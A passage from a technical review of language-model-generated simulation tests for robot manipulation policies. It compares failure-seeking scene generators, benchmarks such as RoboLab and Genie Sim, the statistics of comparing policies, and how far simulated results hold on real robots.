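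7. For unresolved failures, run several new episodes from the same starting scene in a repaired engine or a different one. Repeated failures without an artifact point to the policy. If the result is still unclear, count the episode as unresolved and use the bounds to show how much it could change the score.
8. Put a sample of successes through steps 4 to 6 as well, since a can that lands back in the basket by luck also distorts the score.

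## How can generation be aimed at failures?

If a policy fails in 2% of ordinary scenes, random sampling produces about one failure in every 50 episodes, and many of those failures may expose the same weakness. A search can find failures faster by using the results of earlier episodes to choose the next scene.

### The search loop

```
tested = []       # every scene so far, with its results
causes = set()

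while episodes remain and new causes still turn up:
    candidates = propose(tested)
    candidates = repair_or_drop(candidates)
    scene      = choose(candidates, tested)
    results    = run(policy, scene, repeats=5)
    tested.append((scene, results))

    if any_failure(results) and policy_at_fault(scene, results):
        causes.add(find_cause(scene, results))
```

`propose` determines what varies, such as the position of a can, the wording of the instruction or the whole task. `repair_or_drop` keeps scenes valid, for example by separating objects that overlap. `choose` applies the feedback by favouring scenes that resemble earlier failures or differ from everything tested so far. `policy_at_fault` stands for the checks that separate failures caused by the policy from those caused by the simulator. Ordinary sampling uses the same loop but ignores earlier results.

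Existing systems usually implement only part of this loop. Those described below that report a test budget stop when it runs out, even if new causes of failure are still appearing. They also count failures instead of causes.

### Sampling without feedback

The usual baseline for manipulation is *VLATest* (Zhijie Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which randomly varies ten properties of scenes in the ManiSkill2 simulator. These are the type, position and orientation of the target objects; the number, type, position and orientation of the irrelevant objects; the brightness of the light; and the position and orientation of the camera. A handwritten list rules out impossible pairs, such as an apple inside a Coke can. In the main experiment, objects start at least 15 centimetres apart so that they don't overlap and the task isn't already done. GPT-4o only rewords the instructions.

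The researchers ran seven policies on four tasks, using 18,604 scenes and about 580 GPU hours. They compared conditions, not competing generators. With normal lighting and camera positions, the average success rate was 12.4% for picking up an object and 0.5% for putting one object into another. Policies this weak fail in almost any scene, so searching for scenes that cause failures adds little.

*LADEV* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the group's second system, gives a language model a much larger role. GPT-4o writes descriptions of test scenes, such as three objects including a plastic bottle, and translates them into settings for the SimplerEnv simulator. It also writes and rewords the instructions, and a smaller language model rejects versions whose meaning has changed too much. One command can produce a batch of tests, but the system doesn't feed the results back to GPT-4o, so it doesn't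 learn which scenes are difficult.

LADEV tested the same seven policies on the same four tasks in over 4,000 scenes, and again compared results between conditions. RT-1-400k was the best policy at picking things up, but its success rate on that task fell from 36% to 22% with reworded instructions and to 5% with unfamiliar objects.

VLATest and LADEV seem to disagree about how much moving the camera matters, although both moved it by at most 5 centimetres and 5 degrees. In VLATest, RT-1-400k passed only about 180 of 344 pick-up scenes after the move, whereas in LADEV its success rate fell only from 36% to 30%. The results probably differ because VLATest reran only scenes that the policy had already passed, so its result could only get worse. LADEV used fresh batches of scenes, so its results would also include any failures that the move turned into successes. Starting from successes is a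 good way to find fragile behaviour, but it exaggerates the average effect of a change.

### Learning from earlier failures

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) feeds the test results back to the generator. The tests use SimplerEnv and a single task, picking up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a spoon, from an area of 45 by 40 centimetres. Only the object, its position and its orientation vary. The generator doesn't use a language model.

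The search begins by exploring. It proposes several random scenes and runs the one that differs most from all earlier scenes. Once it has recorded at least one success and one failure, it trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict failures from the three varied properties. It retrains this model after every episode. One version of the search then proposes scenes partly from the neighbourhood of known failures and picks the one with the highest score:

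score = αp + (1 − α)d, with α = min(0.85, i/N).

Here p is the predicted probability of failure, d is the distance to the nearest tested scene (scaled from 0 to 1), i is the current episode number, and N is the episode budget. Suppose scene A is close to earlier failures, with p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, and scene B is in an unexplored region, with p = 0.4 and d = 0.9. At episode 20 of 200, A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.85, so the search tests B. At episode 170, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.48, so the search returns to the area near earlier failures and tests A.

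The researchers gave each method 200 tests and repeated every experiment ten times. The average failure rates were:

| Policy | Random scenes | Diverse scenes, no prediction | Best search with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing diverse scenes barely helped the search find failures, while learning from earlier failures helped a lot for every policy except OpenVLA, which failed in almost every scene anyway. For GR00T-N1.6, the search found about 131 failures in 200 tests instead of 71. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a drop in the policy's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the policy was the same and the lower rate applies only to scenes chosen to make it fail.

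The evidence that the search found more kinds of failure is weaker. The number of GR00T-N1.6 failures rose by over 80%, but the share of the table where they occurred rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. Random testing had already found failures with nearly every object. The search also doesn't check whether an expert could solve the scenes, so if the arm can't reach a spoon in one corner, the random forest will learn to put more spoons there.

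### Choosing scenes unlike the training data

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren et al., 2026) looks for likely failures before running any episodes. It takes a pool of random scenes from VLATest and selects those that the policy's training data covers least. It uses a vision-language model only later, when an agent turns failures into demonstrations for retraining.

To score a scene, VLAMotor feeds its image and instruction to the policy and reads the internal activity just before the policy outputs an action. It then finds the training examples with the most similar activity and checks which actions they contain, giving closer examples more weight. For policies that choose from a list of actions, the score is

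U = support for the strongest other action / support for the policy's action.

If the neighbours give 0.6 of their weight to moving left and 0.2 to the policy's choice of moving right, U is 3. If they give 0.8 to moving right and 0.1 to moving left, U is 0.125. VLAMotor prioritises the first scene because similar training examples mostly don't support the policy's action. Policies with continuous actions get a similar score based on how close their action is to those in the neighbouring examples.

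VLAMotor next removes scenes that produce very similar internal activity, since they may expose the same weakness. If too few remain, it adds other high-scoring scenes, which may bring back near-duplicates. It does not use failures from earlier episodes to select scenes.

### What do 1,108 failures in 1,200 tests mean?

Liao and colleagues tested RT-1-X, OpenVLA and π0.5 on VLATest's four tasks, with 100 scenes for each combination of policy and task. The policies failed in 1,108 of the 1,200 tests, or 92.3%. That sounds like a very effective search, but two of the three policies also fail in most random scenes:

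| Scenes | RT-1-X failures | OpenVLA failures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in the original VLATest study | 93.0% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Random, as rerun for VLAMotor | not given | not given | 83.6% |
| Selected by VLAMotor | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.4% |

(The first row averages the published rates for the four tasks, with equal weight.) In VLAMotor's own comparison, selection raised the number of failures in 800 tests from 669 to 723, so random sampling found 93% as many failures as selection. That is a gain of 6.8 percentage points, but there is no gain over the original VLATest results. VLAMotor's own comparison is the better evidence because the two studies may have used different settings for their random tests.

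The third policy, π0.5, has no random baseline because VLATest doesn't support it. It failed in 385 of the 400 scenes VLAMotor selected, including 93 of 100 pick-up scenes. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, failed in 54% of random pick-up scenes in *FATE-VLA*. VLAMotor may have found scenes that are unusually hard for π0.5, or π0.5 may have been badly suited to this simulated robot. Running π0.5 on 400 random scenes from the same pool would help to show which explanation is right.

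Nobody knows how many causes the 1,108 failures have. VLAMotor's scenes covered 82.7% of the possible object positions, compared with 63.8% for VLATest's, but this coverage doesn't measure the number of causes. A policy that can't grasp a can lying on its side will fail wherever the can is on the table, so a single weakness could produce very high coverage.

The number of solvable scenes is also unknown, but the retraining experiment gives a clue. The three retrained policies passed 683 of 1,200 new scenes, so at least 57% of those tests were solvable. If the same share of the original tests was solvable, that makes about 683. The original policies passed 92, so they failed at least 591 solvable tests, and up to 517 of their other failures could have been in impossible scenes. A competent expert might well solve many of those 517, but the experiment didn't include one. Some of the failures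 could also come from the simulator or the success check.

The 1,108 failures therefore show that these policies did badly in these scenes, but they provide much less evidence that VLAMotor is good at finding weaknesses. The relevant evidence for that is the 54 extra failures in 800 tests and the wider coverage.

### Ninety failures from one cause

Suppose two searches each run 100 episodes with the same policy. The first finds 90 failures, all caused by a can lying on its side. The second finds 10, two from each of five causes: a can on its side, a can behind the basket, a similar can nearby, dim light, and a basket near the edge of the table.

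If each of the five causes makes the robot fail 1% of its ordinary tasks, and the causes don't overlap, the policy fails 5% of those tasks. Fixing the weakness found by the first search would lower that to 4%, while fixing all five found by the second would lower it to zero. The second search is therefore more useful, even though it found one-ninth as many failures.

The result of the comparison would change if cans on their side caused nearly all the ordinary failures, since the other four causes would then matter little. Although the 90 failures don't count as 90 separate discoveries, repeated failures are also useful for studying a known weakness, because they can be used to find the angle at which the grasp begins to fail.

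To count causes, a tester can group failures by the object, the step that went wrong and the robot's movement just before it. The tester can then change one thing at a time. If standing the can upright makes the policy succeed in repeated runs, the can's orientation was probably the cause. If the policy still fails, the tester can lay the can back down and change the light or remove the other objects. Some failures need two conditions together, such as dim light and a dark can, so changing either one prevents them.

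Counting causes also gives a better way to decide when to stop testing. If a tester has sorted 60 failures by cause and three of the causes have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 3/60, or 5%. This Good–Turing estimate assumes that scenes are always drawn from the same distribution. It works for random sampling but is only a rough guide for a search that changes how it selects scenes as it runs.

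### Working backwards from a behaviour

*ReGen* starts with something the robot does and has GPT-4o propose situations that could explain it. If the robot opens a door, for example, it might be letting a pet in. GPT-4o rejects implausible explanations, selects objects from the simulator's library, and adds properties such as their locations. It then writes the conditions the scene must meet, such as the pet being outside the door, and a constraint solver finds coordinates that satisfy them.

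The manipulation experiments used the PyBullet simulator and ten reward functions from RoboGen, with five situations for each. This produced 38 usable environments. Most of the rejected ones needed moving parts that the assets lacked, such as a shelf that opens. The descriptions were more varied than those of the original ten tasks, scoring 0.656 on a text-based measure compared with 0.554. But the robot's work may hardly change, because each new situation keeps the old reward and PyBullet can't simulate a dog walking into the scene. The experiments also don't measure whether the new scenes make a policy fail more often.

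The driving experiments do measure this, using the SafeBench benchmark for self-driving cars. They compared ReGen with ChatScene, which has a language model write dangerous traffic scenes directly, and both systems used the same adversarial behaviour for other road users. In turning scenarios, the collision rate was 83% with ReGen and 70% with ChatScene. In the other three scenario types, the two systems' rates differed by no more than two percentage points. The researchers also inspected ReGen's scenes to confirm that none placed a road user so close that a collision was inevitable.

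Working backwards from a bad behaviour could suit failure testing. Given "the gripper closes beside the cup", a language model might propose possible causes, such as a transparent cup, a reflection or a second cup behind the first. A tester could check each one by running the policy with and without that feature. ReGen doesn't use the policy's results to generate new proposals, so that step would have to be added.

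### New tasks or variations of known ones?

A generator can invent new tasks freely or vary a known task within set limits. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, which allows close control over what changes. Its system, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers in the LIBERO benchmark that set object positions, the camera, the light and colours. The instruction stays the same, and the search uses no language model.

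If a change makes the instruction wrong, Q-DEG repairs the scene with the smallest possible adjustment. For "pick up the bowl next to the plate", it moves the bowl and plate just close enough for the instruction to be true again. It then runs the policy four times and scores the scene by the share of runs that fail. To avoid rewarding many copies of one failure, it sorts scenes into a grid by the policy's internal activity at the start of the episode and counts only the highest score in each cell. Two cells can still contain the same weakness. For example, a red table and a blue table might produce different activity, but the robot misses the bowl for the same reason in both scenes.

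Q-DEG gives a scene a score of zero if all four attempts fail, because the scene may be impossible. Like RoboRecover's filter, this rule excludes some hard but solvable scenes. If a solvable scene has a true failure rate of 90%, the chance of four failures in a row is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so it will usually score zero. A scripted expert could show that some of these scenes are solvable, which would justify keeping them.

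The main advantage of bounded variation is that failures are easier to interpret. If the policy can put a can in a basket but consistently fails when the basket is moved 10 centimetres, there are few possible explanations. A tester can also confirm that the original scene works before changing anything. But a search over 25 numbers will never reveal that the policy can't open a drawer or handle a transparent glass unless someone has included those possibilities.

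Free generation can cover a much wider range of situations. For the SceneSmith tests, Pfaff and colleagues have a language model work out which room and objects a task requires, and what must not already be true at the start. The rest of the scene can vary, so a fruit-moving task could take place in kitchens with very different layouts and clutter. A generator that also invents the task can cover even more situations. But if a policy fails to water a plant in such a scene, the cause could be the unfamiliar watering can, the instruction, the layout or a broken asset. Free generation also creates more chances for an invalid scene, as the missing moving parts in ReGen's environments show.

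None of these manipulation systems both learns from failures during the search and uses a language model to propose scenes. FATE-VLA and Q-DEG do only the first, and LADEV, ReGen and SceneSmith do only the second. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) combines the two approaches to test robots that follow directions through buildings. A language model writes instructions from lists of rooms and objects, and feedback from earlier tests determines which instructions to alter. Mild changes are meant to preserve the part that caused trouble, while aggressive ones are meant to explore new routes.

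*SceneAgent* (2026) describes a similar combination for manipulation. Agents review recordings of a policy, mark where it fails, and build related tasks or scenes in simulation. The policy then attempts those scenes. For the ones it fails, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon programs an expert controller or improves an existing one. A controller that passes the success check is good evidence that the scene is solvable, and a search based on failures alone doesn't provide that evidence.

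For most current policies, bounded variation is probably the better place to start. GR00T-N1.6 fails to pick up seven ordinary objects in over a third of random scenes, so testers can find many failures without inventing new tasks. The results are also easier to act on. Free generation becomes more useful once a policy passes nearly all the variations. Even then, a tester can use it to find a new kind of task, confirm with an expert that the task is possible, and vary the task within limits to find out exactly what goes wrong.

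Scenes from either kind of search can also serve as a fixed test for comparing two policies. A tester can run the search against each policy, combine an equal number of scenes from each run, and test both policies on the full set. Using only scenes where the first policy failed would favour the second, even if the two were equally good.

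## What have generated tests shown, and does it hold on real robots?

Several large evaluations of robot policies now use simulated environments that language models build or can extend. How much of each test a model actually wrote varies a good deal. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, describe a pipeline that generates tasks by the hundred, but their results for robot policies come from 120 tasks that people made. (This is Jenai Yang; Yue Yang led the work on Holodeck.)

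### RoboLab's two sets of tasks

To make a RoboLab task by hand, a person drags objects from a library of about 300 onto a virtual table and attaches an instruction. The user chooses the robot, cameras and lighting only when the test runs, so the same task works for different robots. RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 such tasks, covers picking up and placing objects. In a typical task, the robot puts an apple and an orange on a plate and then a banana in a bowl.

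The automatic route starts with a theme, such as "messy counter". A language model picks objects and describes how they are arranged, such as fruit in a bowl or a mug near it, and ordinary software finds the coordinates, much as in Holodeck. The physics engine then runs for 300 steps. If an object moves more than about 2 centimetres, the model gets a message describing the problem, such as an apple falling off a plate, and revises its plan. Next, a model writes the task code. Software checks that the code parses, that the objects exist, and that objects meant for a container fit inside it. No robot attempts the task at this stage, so a task with an object out of reach could pass.

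The researchers had OpenAI's o1 write 812 tasks for 59 scenes, then asked o1 whether each success check matched its instruction. It judged 76% to be full matches, 23% partial matches and about 1% mismatches. The share of full matches ranged from 91% for instructions that join two requests to 57% for those that depend on colour.

Because o1 graded its own output, the real figures may be worse. In Zhao and Yang's replays, programs generated with RoboLab's method rejected almost half of the successes, although the tasks and language model were different. Yang and colleagues themselves say that a person has to review generated tasks before using them.

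### How five policies did on the 120 tasks

All five policies had been fine-tuned on DROID, a large set of recordings from real robot arms, and none had been trained in RoboLab. Each attempted every task 10 times, or 1,200 episodes per policy.

| Policy | All 120 tasks | Simple (64) | Moderate (39) | Complex (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
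| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0% |

A task's difficulty score is its number of sub-tasks plus 0 to 3 points for the hardest skill involved, from recognising an object (0) to reorienting one (3). A score of up to 2 is simple, 3 or 4 is moderate, and 5 or more is complex. π0.5 did worse on complex tasks than on the rest, but no worse on moderate tasks than on simple ones. It also did better at reorienting objects (28.3%), the skill rated hardest, than at tasks that depend on knowing how an object is used (10.0%).

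A success rate alone does not capture partial progress in failed episodes or mistakes in successful ones. RoboLab also gives partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object, and π0.5 earned 44% of the available credit on complex tasks. The logs of one successful episode show that the robot dropped a milk jug too early and put an orange in the bin by mistake before finishing the task.

When the same tasks were given with vaguer instructions, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. The researchers argue that a policy that understood the goal should do about as well however someone phrases it. That seems a little strict, since a vague instruction can leave out information that a person would want too, but a drop of nearly half is hard to explain by missing information alone.

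### Which scene changes mattered most?

To find out what makes policies fail, the researchers changed one thing at a time in two easy tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting (four kinds of change) | 90–100% | 70–100% |
| Background | 85% | 70% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60% |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95% | 55% |
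| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% |

Moving the wrist camera reduced success rates the most, followed by moving the objects a long way. Only π0.5 was robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%, though the researchers conclude this of the models in general. π0-FAST fell to 70% in dim light, and π0 ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the kind of lighting.

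They also estimated which camera positions and object distances went with success. By Bayes' rule, for a scene setting θ,

p(θ | success) = P(success | θ) p(θ) / P(success).

If every setting is equally likely beforehand, the left side is proportional to the success rate at θ, so it peaks where the policy works best. For object distance, the peak was a little over half a metre from the robot's base, probably because the arm can reach that spot easily. For the wrist camera, it was close to the camera's normal position. This analysis is more useful when several settings vary at once and a table of success rates would have too many cells. Because it covered only two easy tasks, it can't show whether the same changes matter most in the other 118.

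### Genie Sim's 100,000 scenarios

*Genie Sim 3.0* gives language models a larger role. A user describes a scene in a chat, and a language model turns the request into a structured list of objects and relations, asking for clarification if the request breaks the system's rules. A search tool then finds matching assets among 5,140 by comparing descriptions. The model receives these assets in its prompt and writes a short program for the scene. The program randomizes the positions, layouts and choice of objects, so running it repeatedly produces thousands of scenes within minutes. The benchmark reaches more than 100,000 scenarios this way, so many of them are variations produced by the same programs.

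The vision-language model that scores the episodes takes the recorded images and outputs a judgment of whether the robot met the requirements, with reasons. The developers don't report how often this scorer is wrong, which is a serious gap because the models that Saurabh and colleagues tested often made mistakes when judging from video alone.

The published comparison covers four policies, each fine-tuned on simulated data from the platform. Scores run from 0 to 1:

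| Group of tasks | π0.5 | ACoT-VLA | GR00T-N1.7 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (10 tasks) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Manipulation (10 tasks) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Spatial reasoning (8 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The two leading policies could usually pick up an object at a named position (0.80 and 0.81), but no policy scored above 0.30 on any of the four sorting or stacking tasks. None of the four policies scored above 0.02 on clearing a desktop.

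Another set of tests changed one pick-and-place task in five ways. π0.5 scored 0.75 before any changes. Its score fell to 0.49 when the robot began in a different pose, 0.58 when the camera moved, and 0.60 with poorer images, but only to 0.69 with reworded instructions and 0.71 with a new background and lighting. π0 had the smallest average drop of the four models, but only because it started at 0.37 and so could not fall as far.

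RoboLab and Genie Sim both found that moving a camera lowers a policy's performance more than changing how the scene looks. Their results on language seem to conflict because Genie Sim rephrased the instruction, while RoboLab made it vaguer.

### How much did people have to correct?

RoboLab-120 relies entirely on people, and its 812 generated tasks still need human review. In Genie Sim, a user can keep editing a scene through the chat or adjust the model's output by hand, but the developers don't report how many of the 100,000 scenarios anyone checked. For GenManip-Bench, from 2025, a language-model pipeline drafted 200 scenarios and people corrected them. Checking by hand is practical for 200 scenarios, but checking 100,000 would take about 1,700 hours even at one minute each.

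A good automated check can replace some of that work. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) lets users describe test tasks for a block-building robot in plain language, and a model turns the descriptions into code. Before admitting a task, the system places the blocks directly in the finished arrangement and runs the physics with the robot motionless. The success check has to pass once the blocks have settled and keep passing. This catches checks that can never pass and towers that fall over.

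But the check doesn't show that a gripper could build the tower. When a task fails, the repair step may also loosen a tolerance or rewrite part of the success check, so the system can admit a task that no longer matches the user's request. Someone still has to compare the final code with the request. The system helps by labelling later edits by how much they change. A "tweak", for example, must keep the original success condition so that results stay comparable.

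### Can 100 scenes separate two policies?

Pfaff and colleagues compared two versions of a pick-and-place program in their 100 SceneSmith scenes. Both use a motion planner and receive a 3D outline of each candidate object, so neither has to find objects in an image as a VLA model does. The weaker version has no limits on how suddenly the gripper moves and keeps less distance from obstacles, so it should drop or bump things more often.

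The standard version succeeded in 16 of 100 scenes and the degraded one in 12. Treating the two sets of results as independent, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error under the assumption that both versions are equally good. With a combined success rate of 0.14,

z = (0.16 − 0.12) / √(2 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.04 / 0.049 ≈ 0.8.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.4, so two equally good policies would differ by at least this much in roughly two out of five such experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16% against 12% at the usual 5% level, a tester would need about

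n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.04² ≈ 1,200

scenes for each policy.

Both versions ran in the same scenes, so a paired test would be better. It leaves out the scenes where both succeeded or both failed and compares how many of the rest each version succeeded in. The paper's appendix gives only totals for each task: 3 successes against 3 for moving fruit to a plate, 6 against 4 for a can, 4 against 3 for a cup and 3 against 2 for a water bottle, out of 25 scenes each. These totals don't show which scenes changed, but even the most favourable pairing would give a p-value of 0.125, as calculated earlier.

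Pairing could still make a larger experiment much cheaper. The number of scenes needed depends on how often the two versions get different results:

| Better version alone succeeds | Worse version alone succeeds | Scenes needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | about 190 |
| 7% | 3% | about 490 |
| 12% | 8% | about 980 |

The true difference is 4 percentage points in every row. A version that differs only in how roughly it moves might well produce results like those in the first or second row, so several hundred shared scenes could be enough. Publishing the result for each scene would take no extra work and would let readers run this test themselves.

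RoboLab has enough episodes to distinguish its best policies overall. The gap between their success rates, 28.0% and 15.5% over the same 120 tasks, is far too large to be chance. Results on individual tasks are less precise, because with 10 episodes the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 30 percentage points either way. The researchers recommend at least 100 episodes for comparing policies on a single task.

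### What does it mean for a result to hold?

A result from simulation can match a real robot in at least four ways. Take a policy that puts a can in a basket in 90% of simulated episodes:

- The success rate holds if the real robot also succeeds about 90% of the time.
- The ranking holds if the policies that beat this one in simulation also beat it on the real robot.
- The failure conditions hold if whatever ruins the simulated episodes, such as moving the basket, also ruins the real ones.
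- The failure type holds if the robot makes the same mistakes, such as dropping the can as opposed to grasping the wrong object.

A simulator can rank policies correctly but get their success rates wrong. For example, two policies could score 90% and 80% in simulation but 60% and 50% in reality. A simulator could also match the real success rate only because its errors cancel out, if it made grasping too easy and placing too hard.

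A buyer who wants to know whether a robot is good enough needs the success rate, while a developer choosing between two versions needs only the ranking. To improve the policy, the developer also needs to know when and how it fails.

### Success rates and rankings

Genie Sim provides the best evidence on success rates. It fine-tuned one policy, π0.5, on four training sets for each of four tasks, such as picking an object by colour or size. It then tested each of the 16 resulting policies in 50 real and 50 simulated trials with matching starting arrangements. Policies that scored higher in simulation generally scored higher in the real trials, with an R² of 0.931 (1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly).

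The published scores hold up well to closer inspection. On average, the real and simulated scores differ by only 0.05, and the largest gap is 0.13. The agreement doesn't come just from some tasks being harder than others, because R² is still about 0.90 after subtracting each task's average. Simulation also never reversed the order of the four training sets on any task. (Some scores, such as 0.53, are impossible with 50 simple passes and failures, so they must include partial credit and aren't strictly success rates.)

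But the experiment involved only one base policy and four tasks that the developers had set up to match in simulation and reality. It didn't test the 100,000 generated scenarios or the ranking of π0.5, ACoT-VLA, GR00T-N1.7 and π0, which comes from a different robot in simulation only. The developers write that their sim-to-real results make this ranking predictive of real performance. That may be true, but a simulator that is accurate for versions of one model could still be biased towards one family of models over another.

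RoboLab compared how policies rank on RoboLab-120 and on RoboArena. In RoboArena, people at many sites choose their own tasks, run two policies on a real robot without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. RoboArena turns these choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Four of the five policies had RoboArena ratings, and RoboLab-120 ranked those four in the same order.

With four policies, a random order would match one time in 24, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the four underlying models were also published in that order, from PaliGemma in July 2024 to π0.5 in April 2025, so guessing that newer models are better would have worked equally well. A harder test would use policies of similar age and ability, where the ranking isn't obvious. Zhou and colleagues tried this with five recent policies, and extra simulated episodes for one of them changed the order. RoboArena's ratings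 also can't confirm RoboLab's success rates, because a rating doesn't measure how often a policy succeeds.

In both studies, researchers used handmade or carefully matched tasks for the comparison with real robots. They have not made this kind of comparison for scenes that a language model composed freely, such as SceneSmith's or most of Genie Sim's 100,000.

### Editing photographs to predict failure conditions

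RoboLab and Genie Sim both found that moving cameras matters more than changing the background, but neither repeated those changes on a real robot. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted which conditions would cause failures without using a simulator at all, then checked the predictions on hardware. Their system, RoboART, works on real photographs:

1. It takes images from the start of ordinary episodes and has an image model, Imagen 3, edit them to show a new condition, such as a bin at the edge of the mat or a red table. The image model makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all. The result is a set of 100 edited images per condition.
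2. It feeds each edited image to the policy and records the policy's internal activity, which it compares with the activity for the most similar training images. The larger the difference, the stranger the image is to this policy.
3. It flags images whose difference exceeds a threshold, and predicts

success rate = 1 − (share of edited images flagged).

The threshold depends on the policy's normal success rate. Both policies tested succeeded in about 65% of ordinary episodes, so the threshold flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it flagged 90% of images under a new condition, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

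The researchers tested both policies in 12 conditions, running each policy for at least 20 real episodes per condition, for a total of more than 500 trials. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 0.10 and 0.19. With 20 episodes per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 0.09, so the first policy's error is close to the lowest this experiment could show, and the second's is clearly higher.

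Some of RoboART's correct predictions are not obvious. It predicted that changing the table height would matter much more than having a person stand close to the table. A change of a few centimetres cut the first policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made hardly any difference. RoboART also predicted that blue light would be among the three worst conditions, along with the table height and a blue table. These policies had trained under fixed lighting on a pink mat, whereas DROID's recordings come from many places and Genie Sim randomises its lighting. The finding that light and background matter little is therefore probably a result of how the DROID and Genie Sim policies were trained, and a tester can't assume it holds for a new policy.

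The researchers also used the predictions to guide further training. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three worst conditions, and success rates there rose two- to sevenfold. Success rates also rose two- to fivefold with other light and table colours. This is a large gain for about three hours of data, but the researchers didn't compare it with the gain from demonstrations in randomly chosen conditions, so some of it may come from having more varied data.

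RoboART needs no physics engine, object files or success check, so it avoids most of the faults that cause false failures. But it uses only the first image of an episode, and an unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to failure. Editing the lighting doesn't move the shadows, and the overhead and wrist cameras may show the same new object in different shapes. RoboART also doesn't predict what the robot will do wrong, and it can't predict the effect of anything invisible, such as an object's mass, which made a large difference in Zhou and colleagues' can task.

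### The right success rate with the wrong failures

Another way to avoid building scenes is to use a world model, a video generator that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images, the model predicts the next ones, and this repeats until the episode ends. The model has no object positions for code to check, so someone has to judge success from the video.

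Developers usually test world models by comparing success rates. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies also fail in the same way. They ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models and in a reference environment. The reference was a conventional simulator (RoboTwin or LIBERO) for most experiments and a real humanoid robot for two tasks.

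Experts sorted the failures into two types. In a planning failure, the robot tried to do the wrong thing, such as grasping the basket instead of a cloth. In an execution failure, it tried to do the right thing but did it badly, such as dropping the cloth. Suppose a policy has planning failures in 10% of reference episodes and execution failures in 30%, while the world model shows planning failures in 30% and execution failures in 10%. The success rate is 60% in both, but the world model's rate for each type of failure is off by 20 percentage points, and a developer relying on it would spend time fixing the wrong problem.

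Across 20 RoboTwin tasks and five policies, the average error of this kind ranged from 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the world model. Rerunning the simulator itself gave an error of 6 points, so most of the world models' error isn't random variation.

The world models were even less reliable at showing the stage at which policies failed. DW05, the best world model at tracking success rates, had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator across policies. For how often policies failed at each stage of a task, its correlation was 0.05, and no other model exceeded 0.10. Rerunning the simulator gave a correlation of 0.90. In one task, the robot had to arrange three blocks by size, and one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulated episodes. In the world model DreamDojo, this happened in 6% of episodes, and the policy mostly failed while placing a block.

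The researchers also looked for small scene changes that make a policy much less reliable. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in RoboTwin whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with new seeds. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven world models predicted any decline, and both predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small.

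That figure is partly a result of how the pairs were chosen. Each pair sits exactly where the simulator has a sharp drop, so a world model with an equally sharp drop 20 degrees further on would seem to have missed it. But the models also often misjudged which condition was less reliable. Even the best model for each kind of change was right only 59% to 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

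RoboTwin is also an imperfect reference. If a can or bowl flies away in RoboTwin because of the contact error that Zhou and colleagues found, a world model that leaves the object in place would be counted as wrong even though it is closer to reality. This could explain some disagreements in tasks with containers, but it is unlikely to explain disagreements about which block the robot failed to grasp.

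The humanoid results avoid this problem. The robot swept up trash and collected clothes, using four versions of a policy for each task, with 50 real episodes per version. Across the six world models tested, the average error in the frequency of each failure type ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points, which is lower than in RoboTwin. However, A2World matched the real failures best in sweeping, while GE-Sim matched them best in collecting clothes. Testers therefore can't choose a world model based on one task and trust the failures it predicts in another.

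The same method would work for physics-based tests. RoboLab already logs wrong grasps, drops and collisions in simulation, and it simulates a common arm. Logging the same events on a real arm would show whether its policies fail the same way there.

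## Can one pipeline supply both training and test data?

A pipeline that has generated 1,000 scenes for training can generate another 100 for testing with almost no extra effort. The policy has never seen those 100 scenes, but they may contain the same mugs, kinds of task and mistakes as the first 1,000. A high score would then show that the policy has learned to handle what this pipeline produces, which may be much less than it needs to work in a real kitchen.

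### What a policy and its test can share

| Shared | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Object files | The policy learns how to grasp one particular mug |
| Layouts | It can repeat a memorised movement |
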